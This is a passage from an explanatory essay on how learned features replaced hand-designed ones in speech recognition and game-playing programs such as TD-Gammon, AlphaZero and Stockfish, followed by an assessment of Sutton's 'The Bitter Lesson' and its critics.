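The next step was to let training choose the filters. In *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition*, Zeghidour, Xu and colleagues (2018) trained a network to go from the raw waveform to letters without a hidden Markov model. Its first layers followed the log-mel recipe closely, using 25-millisecond windows every 10 milliseconds, squaring the filter outputs and taking a logarithm. But the filters started as random numbers, and training shaped them along with the rest of the network.

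On Librispeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of read speech, learning the filters made almost no difference for clean recordings. The error rate was 3.45 percent with mel filters and 3.44 percent with 40 learned ones. On harder recordings it fell from 11.92 to 11.24 percent. Doubling the number of learned filters lowered it to 10.47 percent, but 80 mel filters were not tested, so some of that gain may come from having more filters. Replacing the language model had a bigger effect, lowering the error rate on the harder recordings from 14.54 to 11.92 percent.

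Like the hand-designed filters, most of the learned ones responded to a narrow band of frequencies. Their spacing followed a curve similar to the mel scale, though with even more filters at low frequencies. The pattern was much the same on both datasets and with either number of filters. Zeghidour and colleagues concluded that the mel scale is not the best choice for speech recognition. Still, the scale seems to have been quite close, given that it came from experiments on hearing and the learned filters had started out random.

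Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021) point out in *LEAF* that researchers have revised the mel scale several times and could not replicate the listening experiments it was based on. Their system, also called LEAF, learns the filters, the averaging over time and the replacement for the logarithm. It did better than mel features on eight audio classification tasks, including speech, music and animal sounds. The team still restricted what training could find. Filters with 401 free weights each tended to overfit, so the team limited each filter to a smooth bump with two adjustable numbers, its center and its width. This reduced the total for 40 filters from 16,040 numbers to 80.

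In several later studies, training barely moved such filters when they started on the mel scale. To test whether this was because the mel scale is nearly ideal, Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn*, started LEAF's filters from four arrangements: the mel scale, another scale based on hearing, even spacing and random spacing. They measured each filter's movement from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap with where it began). When the task was to detect speech, the average movement was 0.13 from the mel scale, 0.07 from even spacing and 0.23 from random spacing. Filters moved more when the task was to identify bird species, but mostly kept their overall arrangement.

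The evenly spaced version did best on both tasks, but all four should have performed about equally well if training had been finding the best filters. Anderson and colleagues therefore blame the training procedure, which seems to get stuck near its starting point, so the filters' lack of movement is poor evidence for the mel scale. The 2018 result is better evidence because its filters started out random and still ended up in a mel-like arrangement. That study trained on transcription and let every weight of a filter vary, and either difference might explain why its filters moved further.

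In the bird experiment, most of the improvement came from replacing the logarithm with a learned function rather than from learning the filters. Ordinary log-mel features gave 69.7 percent accuracy. LEAF reached 71.4 percent with the learned function and fixed mel filters, and 71.8 percent when the filters were learned too.

All these filters stay the same once training ends, whereas the human ear's response changes with the incoming sound. In *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a small network adjusts each filter's width from frame to frame. It was more accurate than LEAF on all eight datasets. Removing a hand-written rule for responding to loudness did little harm and sometimes helped. Accuracy fell much more without a first layer of fixed filters, dropping from 90.9 to 80.1 percent on spoken keywords in one version.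 The study did not test transcription, so it does not show whether adaptive filters would replace log-mel features there.

### Speech input in 2026

Language models that accept speech usually have a speech encoder, a large network that turns log-mel features into input the language model can use. In *LLM can Read Spectrogram*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this learned encoder but kept the hand-designed log-mel features. Their system, Mel-LLM, computes 80 log-mel values per frame, shortens the sequence with a few small convolutional layers and passes the result to the language model.

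Mel-LLM, which has no encoder, had an average word error rate of 7.12 percent across eight public test sets. The rate was 6.97 percent with an encoder that was not pretrained and 5.61 percent with a pretrained one. In a separate test on Microsoft's own recordings, omitting the encoder raised the error rate by a relative 11.3 percent, but by only 3.8 percent with ten times as much training data.

Mel-LLM also recognized emotion in a voice much better than the encoder-based model it came from (66 percent compared with 41 percent). Fan and colleagues suggest that an encoder trained largely for transcription discards tone and other traits of the speaker. If so, the hand-designed features preserved information that the learned ones lost. However, Mel-LLM did worse on spoken questions that required factual knowledge.

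Other developers have dropped log-mel features altogether. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models. The two smallest use mel filters and a speech encoder, but the 12-billion-parameter model uses neither. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces of 640 numbers each, and a single learned table of weights converts each piece into the model's internal format. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* explains that this design is meant to save the time and memory that separate encoders add.

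In Google DeepMind's tests of translating speech into English, the 12B model scored about the same as the larger of the two small models (41.9 vs. 42.0 for German and 42.5 vs. 41.0 for French). But it did much worse on a transcription benchmark cited in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026), where its word error rate was 23.9 percent, compared with 11.8 and 11.1 percent for the small models. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the mel filters, because the small models also have an encoder.

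Although the 12B model has no built-in mel filters, its early layers learned from raw sound to compute something very close to log-mel features, possibly along with other information. Harwath and colleagues compared each layer's activations with log-mel features, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. The similarity was very low at the input but reached 0.95 by the third layer. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe could read almost nothing about pitch from the model's input, but could read it very accurately by layer 4. Phones were easiest to read at layer 11. Probes can't show that the model relies on any of this information.

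That helps explain why log-mel features have lasted while SIFT and HOG have mostly fallen out of use. Log-mel features discard relatively little. At 100 frames a second, 80 values per frame come to 8,000 numbers a second, compared with 16,000 in the waveform, and training can determine how later layers combine them. They also take almost no computation and need no training data, whereas the 12B model has to use some of its layers and training to learn a similar transformation. Harwath and colleagues describe this as reinventing the wheel. Inkling-Small, the other recent model they studied, still takes mel features as input, rounded to a limited set of levels.

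The Gemma model recognizes speech without log-mel features, so their survival is only a limited exception to Sutton's claim. Learned alternatives have also outperformed them, although the margins in transcription have mostly been small. The cosine transform was much less useful to neural networks, since its main benefit was to reduce the computation that Gaussian mixtures needed.

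## What happened to human knowledge in game-playing programs?

Games allow a more direct comparison of hand-designed and learned features than vision or speech do, because two programs can play each other. For decades, human knowledge entered game programs mainly through the evaluation function, a formula that rates a position without playing the game to its end. Like the spam filter's score, early evaluation functions were usually weighted sums of hand-chosen features.

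### Rating a chess position by hand

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a formula for chess that relied mostly on material and mobility. Material counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Mobility is the number of legal moves a player has. Leaving out some smaller terms for weak pawns, White's score is

score = (White's material − Black's material) + 0.1 × (White's moves − Black's moves)

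Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. (Letters give the column and numbers the row, counting from White's side.) Black has a king on g8, a rook on a8 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. White's material is 8 and Black's is 9. White's rook has 12 moves, the king 2 and the pawns 6, for a total of 20. Black's rook has only 5 moves because the pawn on a7 blocks its column. The king has 2 and the pawns 8, for a total of 15. The score is −1 + 0.1 × 5 = −0.5, so the formula favors Black. If each move counted for 0.25 instead of 0.1, the score would be +0.25, in White's favor.

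Changing the weights can't make up for a missing feature. If Black now slid the rook to d8, Black would still be a pawn ahead, but White could capture the rook and give checkmate, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. Neither material nor mobility measures this danger. Chess programs therefore search as well. They generate the possible moves, the replies to each and so on, then apply the formula to the positions at the end. They assume that each player chooses the line with the best score for their own side. Looking one reply ahead is enough to find this checkmate.

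### Samuel's checkers program and Deep Blue

In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that learned its own weights by playing against itself. Samuel still supplied the features, which he designed with checkers experts, as Tesauro explains in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and could replace an uninformative feature with another from the list, but it could not invent new ones. Samuel had hoped for a program that could, but a 1986 review that Tesauro quotes reported that nobody had found a practical way to do it in more than 25 years.

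Chess programmers also let data set some of the weights. *Deep Thought's eval tuning program* describes software from 1988 that adjusted the weights of human-designed chess features in Deep Thought, the predecessor of IBM's Deep Blue. The software used least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors.

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, using 480 custom chess chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton presents this as a victory of massive search over methods based on human understanding of chess. But as Nielsen points out in notes on the essay, Deep Blue also had roughly 8,000 evaluation features, many of them based on expert knowledge. For example, a rook is usually worth more on an open column, where no pawns are in the way. If the pawn blocking a rook had the chance to capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the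 rook about half the credit it would get on an open column, since the pawn might soon move aside. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Experts had suggested many other features after studying games that Deep Blue's predecessors lost.

Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. That seems right, though the match does not show how much each contributed, because Kasparov played against both at once.

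### Backgammon from the raw board

Backgammon is a better test of features because search helps less. Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so the number of positions grows several hundredfold with every turn. Programs in the early 1990s therefore had to rely mainly on their evaluation functions.

Tesauro, also at IBM, trained a neural network called TD-Gammon to estimate White's probability of winning from any position. The network chose the moves for both sides, starting with random weights. After each move, the program changed the weights by

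Δw = α(Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Pₖ

where Pₜ is the estimate at step t, ∇Pₖ is the gradient of an earlier estimate Pₖ with respect to the weights, and α is the step size. This method is called temporal difference learning because it learns from the difference between successive estimates. If White's chance goes from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move, the earlier estimates were probably too low. The rule raises the latest of them at full strength and older ones progressively less. Tesauro set λ to 0.7, so the estimate one step earlier gets 0.7 of the correction and the one before that 0.49. At the end of the game, the actual result, 1 for a win by White and 0 for a loss, takes the place of Pₜ₊₁.

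In the first experiments, the input recorded only the raw state of the game, such as how many pieces stood at each location. Tesauro then added the hand-designed features from Neurogammon, an earlier program that had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. These features measured, for example, the strength of a blockade and the chance that the opponent would hit an exposed piece. For comparison, Tesauro also trained networks with the raw input on more than 15,000 positions from expert play. In most tests, the networks played against Gammontool, a typical commercial program.

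| Program | Input | Learned from | Wins against Gammontool | Wins against Neurogammon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-trained network | Raw board | Expert positions | 59.4% | not reported |
| Neurogammon | Raw board and expert features | Expert games | 65% | – |
| TD-Gammon | Raw board | 200,000 games against itself | 66.2% | 50% |
| TD-Gammon | Raw board and expert features | Over 300,000 games against itself | 73% | nearly 60% |

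A backgammon network trained by self-play, without expert features or expert games, matched a program that had both. It also learned features that a backgammon player could recognize. One of its hidden units (the adjustable features between input and output) responded to who was ahead in the race, and another to Black's chances of a successful attack.

Expert features still seemed to help when Tesauro added them, but the network that used them also trained for longer and had 80 hidden units instead of 40. Larger networks generally played better with either kind of input, so some of the gain may have come from size.

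All the versions of TD-Gammon that played the world's best players had the expert features. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 lost 1 over 40 against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Version 2.0 also had more training than version 1.0 and a short search. Robertie thought that in a few cases the program had found better strategies than top players used. Tesauro saw an advantage in not imitating people, since backgammon experts had by then abandoned many beliefs they had once held almost unanimously.

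### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo, which Google's DeepMind laboratory described in *Nature* in 2016, began with a good deal of human knowledge. Its network received the board as 48 planes, each a 19 by 19 grid with one number per point. Three planes showed the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. Most of the others held quantities programmers had chosen, such as how many stones a move would capture, or whether it would work in a ladder, a chase that can zigzag across the whole board.

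The network first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an internet Go server. It predicted 57.0 percent of moves correctly with all its inputs, and 55.7 percent with only the board and the recent moves. The hand-designed inputs added little accuracy, although DeepMind found that small gains in accuracy could make a large difference in playing strength. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself, and a second network learned to estimate who would win. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1.

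AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, trained without human games and took only 17 planes as input. Eight showed the player's stones over the last eight positions, eight showed the opponent's, and one showed whose turn it was. For every move, the network guided a search of 1,600 simulations. The network then trained to predict the search's move and the game's winner, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

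That result doesn't isolate the effect of human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same design and learning algorithm, but started from human games and used hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. In a separate experiment, DeepMind trained a network of the same design only on human games. That network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day.

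Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, so the ladder planes had saved AlphaGo some learning. AlphaGo Zero also had some built-in knowledge, since DeepMind gave it the rules, a network suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game.

AlphaZero (2018) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, and dropped the assumption about rotations and reflections because it doesn't hold in chess. In nine hours, it trained on 44 million chess games against itself, generated on about 5,000 of Google's specialized processors. After about four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program that still had a hand-written evaluation. In a 1,000-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions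 a second while Stockfish examined 60 million, so its learned evaluation made up for a search that was a thousand times slower.

All this took a great deal of computation. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that if someone had tried AlphaZero's method in 1997, Deep Blue would have easily beaten the resulting program.

MuZero (2020) did not need the rules for its search, although the game software still enforced them in actual play. AlphaZero had used the rules to work out the board position after each move it considered. MuZero instead learned a model that predicted only what the search needed: the reward, the likely good moves and the expected result. The model's internal state did not have to match the board in any way a person could read. MuZero equaled AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games, which it played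 from the images on the screen.

### Stockfish keeps some inputs designed by people

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers develop by testing each proposed change over thousands of games. It scored positions with a hand-written formula that combined many chess concepts, which experts had designed and tuned. In August 2020 the project added an alternative, an "efficiently updatable neural network" (NNUE), a type of network that developers of shogi programs had introduced. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from the evaluations of millions of positions after a moderately deep search. Those evaluations presumably came largely from the hand-written formula.

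Stockfish with the network played 60,000 games against Stockfish with the hand-written evaluation. The network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 63 percent, which is a lead of 93 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The lead was 89 points when both versions ran on eight processor threads instead of one.

At first Stockfish used both evaluations. That same month, the developers made it use the network for positions with fairly even material and the faster hand-written formula for lopsided ones. This gained about 20 Elo points, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a reference page on the design. In July 2023 they deleted the formula, which was about a quarter of Stockfish's code. Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions, reproduces their explanation in *Remove classical evaluation*. The developers thought the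 formula was probably the best of its kind, but removing it lowered the rating by only about 2 Elo points in each of three 100,000-game tests. They had also kept it hoping to get ideas from it for new network inputs, but that had not happened.

The network's inputs have always reflected human choices, though. Each input in the 2020 design combined the position of a player's king with that of one other piece, such as "king on g1, own knight on f3." Ten kinds of piece on 64 squares give 640 possibilities. With one spare input, that makes 641 for each of the 64 king squares, or 41,024 for each player's half of the network. This arrangement lets the network give a knight a different value depending on where the king is. It also saves time, because when a bishop moves to an empty square, only one input in each half turns off and one turns on, so the program can update its earlier calculation instead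 of starting again.

In November 2025 Stockfish's developers added inputs for threats. Each input represents one piece attacking the square another occupies, such as a white knight on f3 attacking a black pawn's square on e5, according to the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025). The work took more than half a year and gained about 14 Elo points in one test. The threat inputs were included in Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, which as a whole was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, according to Stockfish.

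In February 2026, the developers removed the inputs for threats against kings. In April they added inputs for pawns that block each other's advance (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, 2026). Stockfish 19, released in September, dropped redundant threat inputs and added features for pairs of pawns. It was up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18, although the release also included better training methods.

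The threat inputs add no new information, because the locations of the pieces already determine what they attack. But Stockfish can examine over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, which leaves time for only a small network. The new inputs probably help by making threats easier for that network to use. People still choose to include threats as inputs, but unlike with the old hand-written terms, training determines how much each one matters.

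Stockfish's training data also depends on a learned evaluation, because the developers scored hundreds of billions of positions with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open project based on AlphaZero's method. Stockfish has nevertheless beaten Leela in several finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* (2026), Stockfish won 36 games, lost 21 and drew 43 in their 2025 match. Stockfish didn't have the threat inputs yet, so they can't explain that result. In 2026 it beat another program, Reckless, by 41 wins to 23, with 36 draws.

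### What AlphaZero learned about chess

Since AlphaZero learned chess without human games, its features might have had little in common with human ideas. To check, McGrath and colleagues (2022), who included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took positions from human games and calculated the value of many chess concepts in each, including the terms of Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They then probed every layer of the network for those values at many points in training.

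Probes could read many of the concepts well, often much better from the middle layers than from the input. McGrath and colleagues came closer to showing what AlphaZero relied on when they tried to predict its evaluation of a position from the human concepts. Material became a good predictor early in training, and mobility and king safety mattered more later. The piece values that best fitted AlphaZero's evaluations came to resemble the usual 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. This evidence is still correlational, because the analysis did not intervene on the network.

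AlphaZero began by trying all first moves about equally and narrowed its choices over time. In recorded human games, by contrast, players at first strongly preferred to move the king's pawn, and their first moves became more varied over the centuries.

Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse line that its search had considered. They treated a direction in the network's activations as a candidate concept if it was consistently stronger along the chosen line.

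Most candidates were of no use for teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if a weaker network could learn it from example positions and then choose better moves in new ones. The second kept concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than the patterns in human games. The team then gave four top grandmasters positions illustrating the remaining concepts. The players chose their own moves, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first.

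The sample was only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. They also saw example moves rather than a definition of the concept. Still, the result suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge, at least if they are among the best players and the concepts have been heavily filtered.

### Who decided what counted as winning

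People wrote the winning condition for all of these programs. Tesauro's first backgammon networks received 1 or 0 for the result. Later versions distinguished ordinary wins from gammons, which count double, and learned to account for the difference. DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo for winning but not for the size of the win, so AlphaGo would give up points to make a narrow victory safer. Samuel had to add a second goal by hand, an advantage in material, because his program did not learn well enough from the final result alone.

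Unlike most things people value, Go and chess had agreed rules for deciding the winner long before anyone wrote a program to play them. In the Atari games, MuZero learned to predict points, but the games' original programmers had already decided what earned them.

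## What does the bitter lesson claim, and how much of it does the history support?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), Sutton makes two claims, using examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The history supports the first claim much better than the second.

### What Sutton claims

The first claim is that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, "by a large margin." Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually plan as if they will always have the same computing power, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But much more computing power becomes available in slightly longer than a typical project takes, and methods that can use it pull ahead. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computation, search and learning,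 and summarizes the history in four steps:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning.

Sutton accepts that building in knowledge and using more computation don't have to conflict. In practice they do, because researchers have limited time, become attached to one approach, and add specialized knowledge that makes their programs too complicated to benefit much from faster computers.

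Sutton's second claim is that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex," so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. They should build in only the methods an agent needs to discover such things for itself. This goes well beyond the first claim, because learned features could overtake hand-designed ones in every field while the winning programs still depended on a few assumptions that people had supplied.

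Some readers take the bitter lesson further than Sutton does. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a soft reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a hard reading, that scale is all anyone needs. Sutton rejects the hard reading. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (August 2026), he said that researchers do need "fancy algorithms," as long as these scale with computation.

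The essay is only about performance, meaning how well programs play games, transcribe speech or recognize objects as computing power grows. Sutton does not discuss safety, what goals an agent should have, or whether people can control the resulting agents. The essay therefore bears on only the first two of the five steps in the argument about control: that learned features overtook hand-designed ones, and that their advantage is general.

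### Why hand-designed features would win first and lose later

An invented example shows one way the pattern could arise. Suppose two programs learn the same task from n labeled examples and end up with these error rates:

hand-designed features: 0.10 + 10/n

learned features: 1000/n

The first program has only a few weights to set, so it needs little data. But its features leave out information that the task requires, and more examples can't restore it, so its error never falls below 0.10. The second program also has to learn its features. It needs a hundred times as much data to make the part of its error that depends on the number of examples equally small, but its error has no such lower limit.

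| Examples | Error with hand-designed features | Error with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.105 | 0.500 |
| 5,000 | 0.102 | 0.200 |
| 9,900 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

The lines cross where 0.10 + 10/n = 1000/n, which gives n = 990/0.10 = 9,900. A researcher with 5,000 examples would find that hand-designed features produce half as many errors as learned ones, and might reasonably conclude that the task needs human insight. With 100,000 examples, the learned features produce a tenth as many errors as the hand-designed ones.

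If the floor is a and the other two constants are b and c, the lines cross at n = (c − b)/a. Better hand-designed features delay the crossing. Halving the floor to 0.05, for example, moves it to 19,800. Building some knowledge into the learning program brings it closer. If convolution, or training on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, lowered c from 1000 to 500, the lines would cross at 4,900. Human knowledge can therefore help learned features overtake hand-designed ones, as it seems to have done for AlexNet. The lines never cross if the hand-designed program has a floor of zero because its built-in assumptions are exactly right, or if the learning program has a floor at least as high as the hand-designed program's, perhaps because its labels are unreliable.

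Hand-designed features stay ahead when data is scarce. If only 2,000 people have ever had a scan for some rare disease, faster computers alone won't let learned features overtake them. An early respondent to Sutton, den Hengst, noted that the useful data for a task may be naturally limited, and argued that Sutton had credited computation with progress that was partly due to good datasets. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, had also posted a response by late April 2019, and discussed the relative importance of models, data and computation in an interview with TWIML AI.

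Sutton's essay has a gap because he writes about computation, while the crossing in the example depends on data. The two are almost interchangeable in games, where a program can produce millions of new examples by playing itself, but somebody has to collect examples of photographs and speech.

The Vision Transformer is the clearest crossover in the three histories. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, and outperformed them only when trained on a far larger dataset. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes an explanation from Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, who says that most methods stop helping at large scale because they are "extra training data in disguise."

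### What people went on choosing

In all three fields, developers dropped much of what people had designed, but they kept some of it and made new choices elsewhere.

| Field | Dropped | Still chosen by hand | New choices elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | SIFT, HOG, part templates; in some networks, convolution | Size of image patches | Architecture: layers and connections. Data: which images, crops and color changes. Objective: terms that correct unwanted features |
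| Speech | Cosine transform, Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models | Log-mel features in many systems; length of each frame | Architecture: limits on filter shapes. Data: hours and type of speech. Objective: matching transcripts |
| Games | Evaluation formulas, human games; in MuZero, the rules during search | The winning condition; Stockfish's inputs | Architecture: networks suited to a board. Data: how programs generate and score positions. Objective: predicting the search's move and the result |

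The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people now put their intelligence into designing networks, building training sets and deciding what the labels should teach. In his view, this builds in just as much knowledge as before, and calling it progress without human input is "sleight of hand."

Brooks's main example was convolution. He predicted that making a network learn for itself that an object can appear anywhere in the frame would increase the computation needed for training by "many orders of magnitude." Another was color constancy, people's ability to see a surface as the same color in different light. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. People don't make this error because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Brooks thought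 that tens of millions of training images were far too few to teach a network how pixel colors relate to the real colors of objects.

Brooks also wanted to count all the resources each approach uses, including money and energy as well as human effort. Moore's law was slowing, only large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain runs on 20 watts.

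The prediction about convolution was wrong, at least at large scale. The Vision Transformer, which doesn't use convolution, took less computing time to train than the convolutional network it narrowly beat. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) also supports Sutton. Equivariance means that when the input shifts or turns, the output changes in a matching way. A design change meant to make vision networks more equivariant did help, but larger models, more data and modern training methods helped much more. However, the networks were less equivariant on new images than on their training images, especially on unfamiliar kinds of image. That partly supports Brooks, because equivariance guaranteed by a network's design doesn't depend on which images the network has seen.

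Brooks is right that human work has moved rather than disappeared, but "just as much" seems too strong. The designer of a feature has to know how to tell a Samoyed from a wolf in terms of pixels, while someone who labels a photograph "Samoyed" doesn't.

The slowdown in Moore's law matters less than it might seem. Nielsen expected the slowdown, but guessed that specialized and three-dimensional chips could still increase computing power per dollar by a factor of a million or more over a few decades. Nielsen also expected many organizations to become willing to spend millions on training a network.

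### How blank was AlphaZero's slate?

DeepMind's researchers described AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa," from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) objected that its programmers had supplied the tree search and the convolutional layers as well as the rules and the board's symmetries. He pointed out that even the decision to leave those symmetries out of AlphaZero was a human one.

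Marcus compared these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no rules, no game-specific representation and no tree search, so it was closer to a blank slate. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go, seen it fail and not reported the failure. There was no direct evidence for this, but the general worry is reasonable, because if researchers publish only the successes of learning with little built-in knowledge, that approach will look better than it is.

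MuZero later weakened part of the objection. It plans without being told the rules, and the same method learned both Go and Atari games, although each game needed separate training. MuZero still uses tree search, which counts against DeepMind's talk of a blank slate but not against Sutton's argument, because search is one of the two general methods he recommends.

The remaining disagreement is about how specific the built-in part should be. Marcus cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem, so every learner has to favor some solutions over others. A commenter on Brooks's post described the aim as encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and added that it isn't at all obvious how to do this. In the invented example, knowledge that rules out right solutions creates the floor of 0.10.

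### When the built-in knowledge is exactly true

Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. Physics is a good place to test this advice because some of its symmetries are exact. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms with it. An equivariant network has this property whatever its weights, while an unconstrained network has to learn it.

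Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four types of network to predict energies and forces, using up to 34 million examples. For each type, the lowest error at a given amount of computation C closely followed a power law:

error = F × C^(−γ)

A larger γ means that the error falls faster as computation grows. It was 0.14 for the unconstrained network, which has no built-in symmetry, and 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 for networks with increasingly detailed representations of geometry. Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the error by about 28 percent for the unconstrained network and by about 60 percent for the most detailed one. The unconstrained network falls further behind as computation grows, whereas it caught up in the crossover example. The ordering was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of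 the number of calculations.

They also tried two ways of teaching the symmetry through training, but neither raised γ. One showed the unconstrained network rotated copies of each molecule, and the other penalized answers that did not rotate correctly.

These results are a problem for Sutton's second claim, though perhaps not yet a large one. The biggest networks tested fit on a single graphics card, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because their training was unstable. They also cite successful networks for protein folding and molecular simulation that have no built-in symmetry. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) did use transformers, on a task involving interacting rigid bodies. Training on rotated copies of the data could make up for the unconstrained network's need for more data, given enough passes, but the equivariant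 network did better at every computing budget they tested.

All these networks learn their features, so neither study supports a return to designing them by hand. People built in one fact about space and left the rest to training. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggested that the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That fits the evidence fairly well, since there is an exact formula for rotation but none for what makes a dog look like a Samoyed.

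### Did Sutton choose only favorable examples?

In all of Sutton's examples, search or learning won. Nielsen points out that people build operating systems and pocket calculators by writing explicit instructions, and that progress in factoring large whole numbers has come much more from human understanding than from faster computers. Nielsen thinks that excluding these examples because they are not AI problems comes close to defining AI as whatever explicit methods are bad at.

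That is a good objection to a law about all computing, but a weaker one to a claim about advanced agents, because people want agents to do many things that nobody has managed to write rules for, such as understanding a scene or a request. An agent can also use a calculator without learning arithmetic.

The results are more mixed in a broader sample. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialized ones for nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, molecules and proteins. Language models were competitive in some settings, such as predicting from only a few examples. But in one study, three forecasting systems did as well or better after researchers removed their language models, which made the systems much smaller. In another, describing the same graph in different words changed a language model's accuracy by 4.8 to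 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Rezaee concludes that specialization is "relocated rather than eliminated," because several research communities responded to problems like these by adding specialized components again.

This is evidence about built-in structure, since the specialized models usually learn their features too. The review also includes TabPFN, a model for tables that learns most of its assumptions from many synthetic tasks rather than getting them from a specialized architecture. It is competitive with well-tuned specialized networks in some settings, which is the kind of result Sutton would expect.

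### Language models and Sutton's later position

Language models are the most prominent use of large-scale learning since 2019, but Sutton does not regard them as a clear success for the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

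The ICLR Blogposts article calls this dependence on text a "human knowledge loophole." In Sutton's essay, the human knowledge that loses out is only what researchers build into a program, so knowledge in the training data doesn't count. But developers now select training text to improve results on particular tests, which the article compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. The comparison is useful, but choosing a text influences what a model learns without specifying which features it should form, so the developer has less precise control than a rule would give.

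By August 2026 Sutton was describing language models as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They improved enormously by learning from the internet, but the internet is finite. Many companies are adding synthetic data, which is training examples generated by programs. Sutton called this "just a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulation of it. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good.

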